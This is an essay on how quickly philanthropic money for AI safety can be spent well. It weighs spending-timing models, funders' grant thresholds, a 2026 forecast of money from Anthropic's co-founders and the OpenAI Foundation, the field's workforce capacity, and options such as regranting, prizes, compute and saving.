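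*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates the best rate of spending on safety before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It models a single funder with about $4 billion who wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. Each year the funder can spend money on research, spend it on influence over how companies develop AI, or invest it. If there was an even chance of AGI by 2030, the best plan was to spend about 25 to 35 percent of the capital each year until then. If the even chance came only by 2050, the best rate was about 5 to 15 percent. Returns to money fell sharply in the model, since ten times the starting capital only about doubled the measure of success.

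*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends much slower spending than Cook and Corlouer's model, at around 3 percent a year once the expected date of AGI is within a few decades, and less if that date passes without AGI. Even with an aggressive timeline, its best rate never exceeds 5 percent. This is partly because its model also counts the value of money left over after AGI arrives, which donors could spend on other good things. Cook and Corlouer assume a funder who cares only about whether AGI goes well, so unspent money is wasted. A donor who expects philanthropy to matter little after AGI should choose a rate closer to theirs. The exact percentages in both models don't deserve much trust, because they rest on guesses about how research improves safety.

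Short timelines also shrink the list of useful projects, which people who favour fast spending mention less often. A doctoral programme that starts in 2027 is worth little if the important decisions come in 2029. So although shorter timelines make a dollar now better than a dollar later, they can also make returns fall faster this year, because more of the money has to go to work that can finish quickly.

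### What funders have said about their standards

Funders' bars for grants rose between 2022 and 2023, though they should have fallen if returns had fallen a lot. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism in November 2022, after FTX collapsed and shares in Meta (formerly Facebook), the source of its main donors' wealth, fell. It then ranked nearly all the grants it had made in those areas over the previous 18 months and set a new bar. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) reported that about 40 percent of that money would clearly have qualified under the new bar, and about 70 percent under looser conditions, such as a grant taking little time to investigate, with 55 percent as his best single guess.

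Karnofsky stressed that the other 45 percent were not bad grants. The bar reflected Open Philanthropy's wealth as much as the quality of the projects. Open Philanthropy estimated how much it could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and looked at what different cut-offs in the ranking would cost. It then chose one, partly by intuition, that left room for its spending to roughly double. Karnofsky had seen several attempts to estimate the value of each dollar directly, but didn't trust them enough to act on them.

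In the exercise, Open Philanthropy accounted for diminishing returns within single organisations, sometimes ranking the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million. A similar ranking would be useful evidence of how quickly returns fall within its much larger 2026 grants, which run to tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky did not publish the 2023 tiers, although the heads of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone offered to have theirs made public.

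The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) illustrates what donors' money would buy at different levels of funding. The fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those with an average score above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. For the illustrations, the fund ranked six months of applications and wrote fictional grants typical of each funding level.

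| Money for six months | Threshold | A typical grant added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | well above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer scientist to study new ways that AI models fail |
| $1m | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning researcher to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5m | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of essays about AI into Spanish |
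| $7.5m | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced little |
| $10m | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund's managers thought unimportant |

Returns clearly fall down the list, but how fast they fall can't be measured from the scores, because a project that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2, and the managers scored carefully only near the threshold. The supply of projects worth funding can also grow. Before November 2022, the fund never had enough applications above 2.0 to spend $7.5 million in six months. By August 2023, it thought it could spend that much on them, because the number and quality of applications had risen.

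Evidence from 2026 is thinner, and it comes from people with an interest in the answer. Coefficient Giving said in September that it expected to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. That suggests it still turns down some useful work. But "good" could mean worth doing if there were more money, or worth doing if somebody had time to check the proposal, and these have different implications for returns.

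Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, wrote that some parts of the field did not yet show strongly diminishing returns. In his experience at Coefficient Giving, a week or so of shallow research into a neglected area could turn up exciting things to fund. If that is typical, some of the field's best opportunities are still undiscovered, and estimates based on last year's applications will show returns falling faster than they really do. But early grants would be expected to do best in neglected areas, and Hazell was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers.

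Hazell's later impression that funders had become less rigorous suggests instead that returns may have fallen. A funder that checks projects less carefully can keep the same official standard and still fund more bad ones. For example, if it aims for projects worth at least ten units per $1,000 but half of the borderline ones turn out to be worth two, its actual returns fall.

Only a review of finished grants could settle how fast returns fall. Coefficient Giving's staff have surveyed people now working on AI safety about what influenced them, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* concludes that past field-building grants had "large and predictable effects". The survey is useful evidence that such work can succeed, but the funder ran it, and people who left the field or never entered it are hard to reach. It also covers money spent when the field was much smaller. Independent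 assessors could rate a random sample of grants from 2024 and 2026 on the same scale, without knowing the year of each, but the 2026 grants will need another year or two before the comparison is fair.

### Chuzeville's model of the coming money

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to compare future money with the field's capacity to use it. It starts with the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's co-founders, then estimates when they can turn shares into cash, how much they will pay out each year, and what fraction will go to AI safety in a strict sense. Chuzeville called it a scenario and invited people to challenge the numbers.

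| | Anthropic's co-founders | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Assets for philanthropy | $78.3bn | $221.5bn |
| When much more becomes available | 2028 | 2028 |
| Annual money for AI safety from then on | $3.68bn | $3.17bn |
| As a share of assets | 4.7% | 1.4% |

The two streams add up to about $6.84 billion a year, compared with $0.41 billion in 2027. The last step caps spending at what the supply of talent allows. In 2028 the field can use only $0.92 billion well. Its capacity then grows by roughly 50 percent a year, passes $6.84 billion in 2033 and reaches $14.86 billion in 2035. Between 2028 and 2032, about $20 billion is held back, paid out in stages or spent on building capacity.

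Chuzeville's starting figure of $0.22 billion for total funding in 2025 looks too low. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. A strict definition of safety funding might exclude some of its field-building, but a careful estimate for all private funders was about $508 million. From that base, the model's $6.84 billion would be a 13-fold increase rather than a 31-fold one. It would be about four times the private grants forecast for 2026.

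With a higher baseline, the field's capacity would also reach $6.84 billion sooner. If capacity in 2028 were higher in the same proportion, at about $2.1 billion, and grew at the same rate, it would reach that level around 2031. The model's figure for 2028 is already hard to defend, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $0.92 billion in 2026. Those commitments show that the field's largest funder disagrees with the model, but they don't prove that the field has the capacity, because they cover several years of work and nobody knows yet how well grantees will use them.

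The estimate of future funding is just as uncertain. Chuzeville published it in July, four months before Anthropic's shares began trading. At the 23 November share price, the co-founders' pledge was worth about $118 billion, roughly 50% more than he assumed. If the same share of the pledge reached AI safety, the total would be about $8.7 billion a year. The annual total also leaves out the company's own fund and gifts from Anthropic's employees, which should start in 2027.

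The OpenAI Foundation's part could be much too high. The foundation doesn't need to wait until 2028 to give, and in its first large year of giving it put perhaps $130 million to $250 million into AI resilience. Only part of that is model safety. It would have to give at least 12 times as much to reach $3.17 billion a year. Both estimates therefore depend more on what a few people decide than on the arithmetic that follows.

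A rougher check uses the number of people in the field. Suppose each person costs $500,000 a year, including some computing power, and the workforce keeps growing by 40 percent a year.

| Year | Low count of people | Annual cost | High count of people | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,400 | $0.7bn | 3,500 | $1.8bn |
| 2028 | 2,700 | $1.4bn | 6,900 | $3.4bn |
| 2030 | 5,400 | $2.7bn | 13,400 | $6.7bn |

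The field could use more than $3 billion a year by 2028 on the high count, or by 2031 on the low count. Both dates are optimistic for philanthropy, because companies and governments already pay many of these people. The 40 percent growth rate is also optimistic, since part of it probably came from better counting. At 26 percent growth, the field could use $4.4 billion in 2030 on the high count and $1.8 billion on the low count. Using several billion dollars a year looks possible within a few years, but doing so in 2027 would require either much more money per person or a much lower bar for funding.

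### Spending at scale, and how it could fail

Proposals for using much larger sums try to get around the shortage of people in different ways.

**Regranting.** Funders could give budgets to many people who each choose recipients. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, recommends this and direct giving by individuals, because large funders can be slow and tend to share one view of what matters. Regranting should find projects that a central team would miss, but it is a poor way to spend billions with grants of the present size. Manifund's grants average about $42,000, so $1 billion would pay for almost 24,000 of them, several times the number of people in the field even on the high count. Regrantors with money left over would probably fund projects that others had good reasons to reject. A shared record of rejections would reduce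 that risk but make the regrantors' judgements less independent.

A funder can offer a large prize for a result and let anyone compete for it. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, for private spaceflight, led teams to spend more than $100 million. Prizes need fewer grantmakers because judging happens after the work is done. They suit AI safety only where success is easy to define, such as finding a flaw that somebody has hidden in a model. Nobody knows how to write a test that a safe AI system would pass and a dangerous one would fail, and a large prize for passing a bad test would pay researchers to exploit its weaknesses. Competitors also need funding while they work. If most of them already work on AI safety, the prize mainly moves scarce researchers from one problem to another.

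**Computing power** could use up a great deal of money quickly. At $4 an hour per chip, $1 billion would run about 28,500 chips for a year, or around eight for each person on the high count. Some research teams could easily use more than that. But many people in the field work on policy or operations and need almost none, and the rest can learn only from the experiments they have time to check. Some of the experiments could also make AI more capable, and much of the money would go to the technology companies whose products the field is trying to make safe.

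A few big organisations could handle more money with fewer grant decisions. Resolution's base grant of $108 million comes to $27 million to $54 million a year if it lasts two to four years. At that rate, using $5 billion a year would take 93 to 185 organisations of its size. With seven founders each, they would need roughly 650 to 1,300 founders, while the whole field has 1,400 people by the low count. This approach could therefore use billions a year only if institutions became much larger than Resolution is today, probably by using AI systems for much of the research. A large institution may also commit to one research plan and continue after it has failed, because hundreds of jobs depend on it. Funders can limit this risk by paying in stages, as Coefficient Giving did with part of Resolution's grant.

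Saving money for later lets donors avoid funding weak projects and learn what works, but they will then compete with everyone else who waited. Suppose private funding rises from $1.60 billion in 2026 to $6.84 billion in 2028 while the stock of opportunities doubles. On the logarithmic curve, the last dollar spent in 2028 would do about 47 percent as much good as the last dollar spent in 2026. A dollar saved in 2026 at 5 percent a year would have grown to $1.10 by 2028, but would still do only about half as much good as if the donor had spent it at once, even before accounting for the chance that it comes too late.

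The answer reverses if the new money doesn't arrive. If other donors cut their giving after a fall in AI companies' share prices, a saved dollar could be worth more in 2028 than in 2026, since it would keep good organisations open. Savings invested in AI companies would lose value at the same time, so a donor who saves for this reason should hold something else. The more common failure may be that a donor who intends to wait two years can easily end up waiting ten.

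*we need unhobbled donors* suggests ways to fund AI safety sooner without increasing total giving. A donor who plans to support AI safety later could swap with one who supports another cause now, so that the first pays for global health in 2028 and the second pays for AI safety today. Anthropic employees could also borrow against their future gifts. Swaps depend on trust, because the second donor has no easy remedy if the first changes their mind. Loans are riskier, since the employee still owes the money if the shares fall. The post also proposes that large funders repay the early backers of projects they later decide to expand, which would let a small donor use the same $50,000 several times. This would reward people for finding good projects early, but it would also encourage them to back whatever they expect Coefficient Giving to like. That would weaken the main reason for having more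 donors, which is that they might choose differently.
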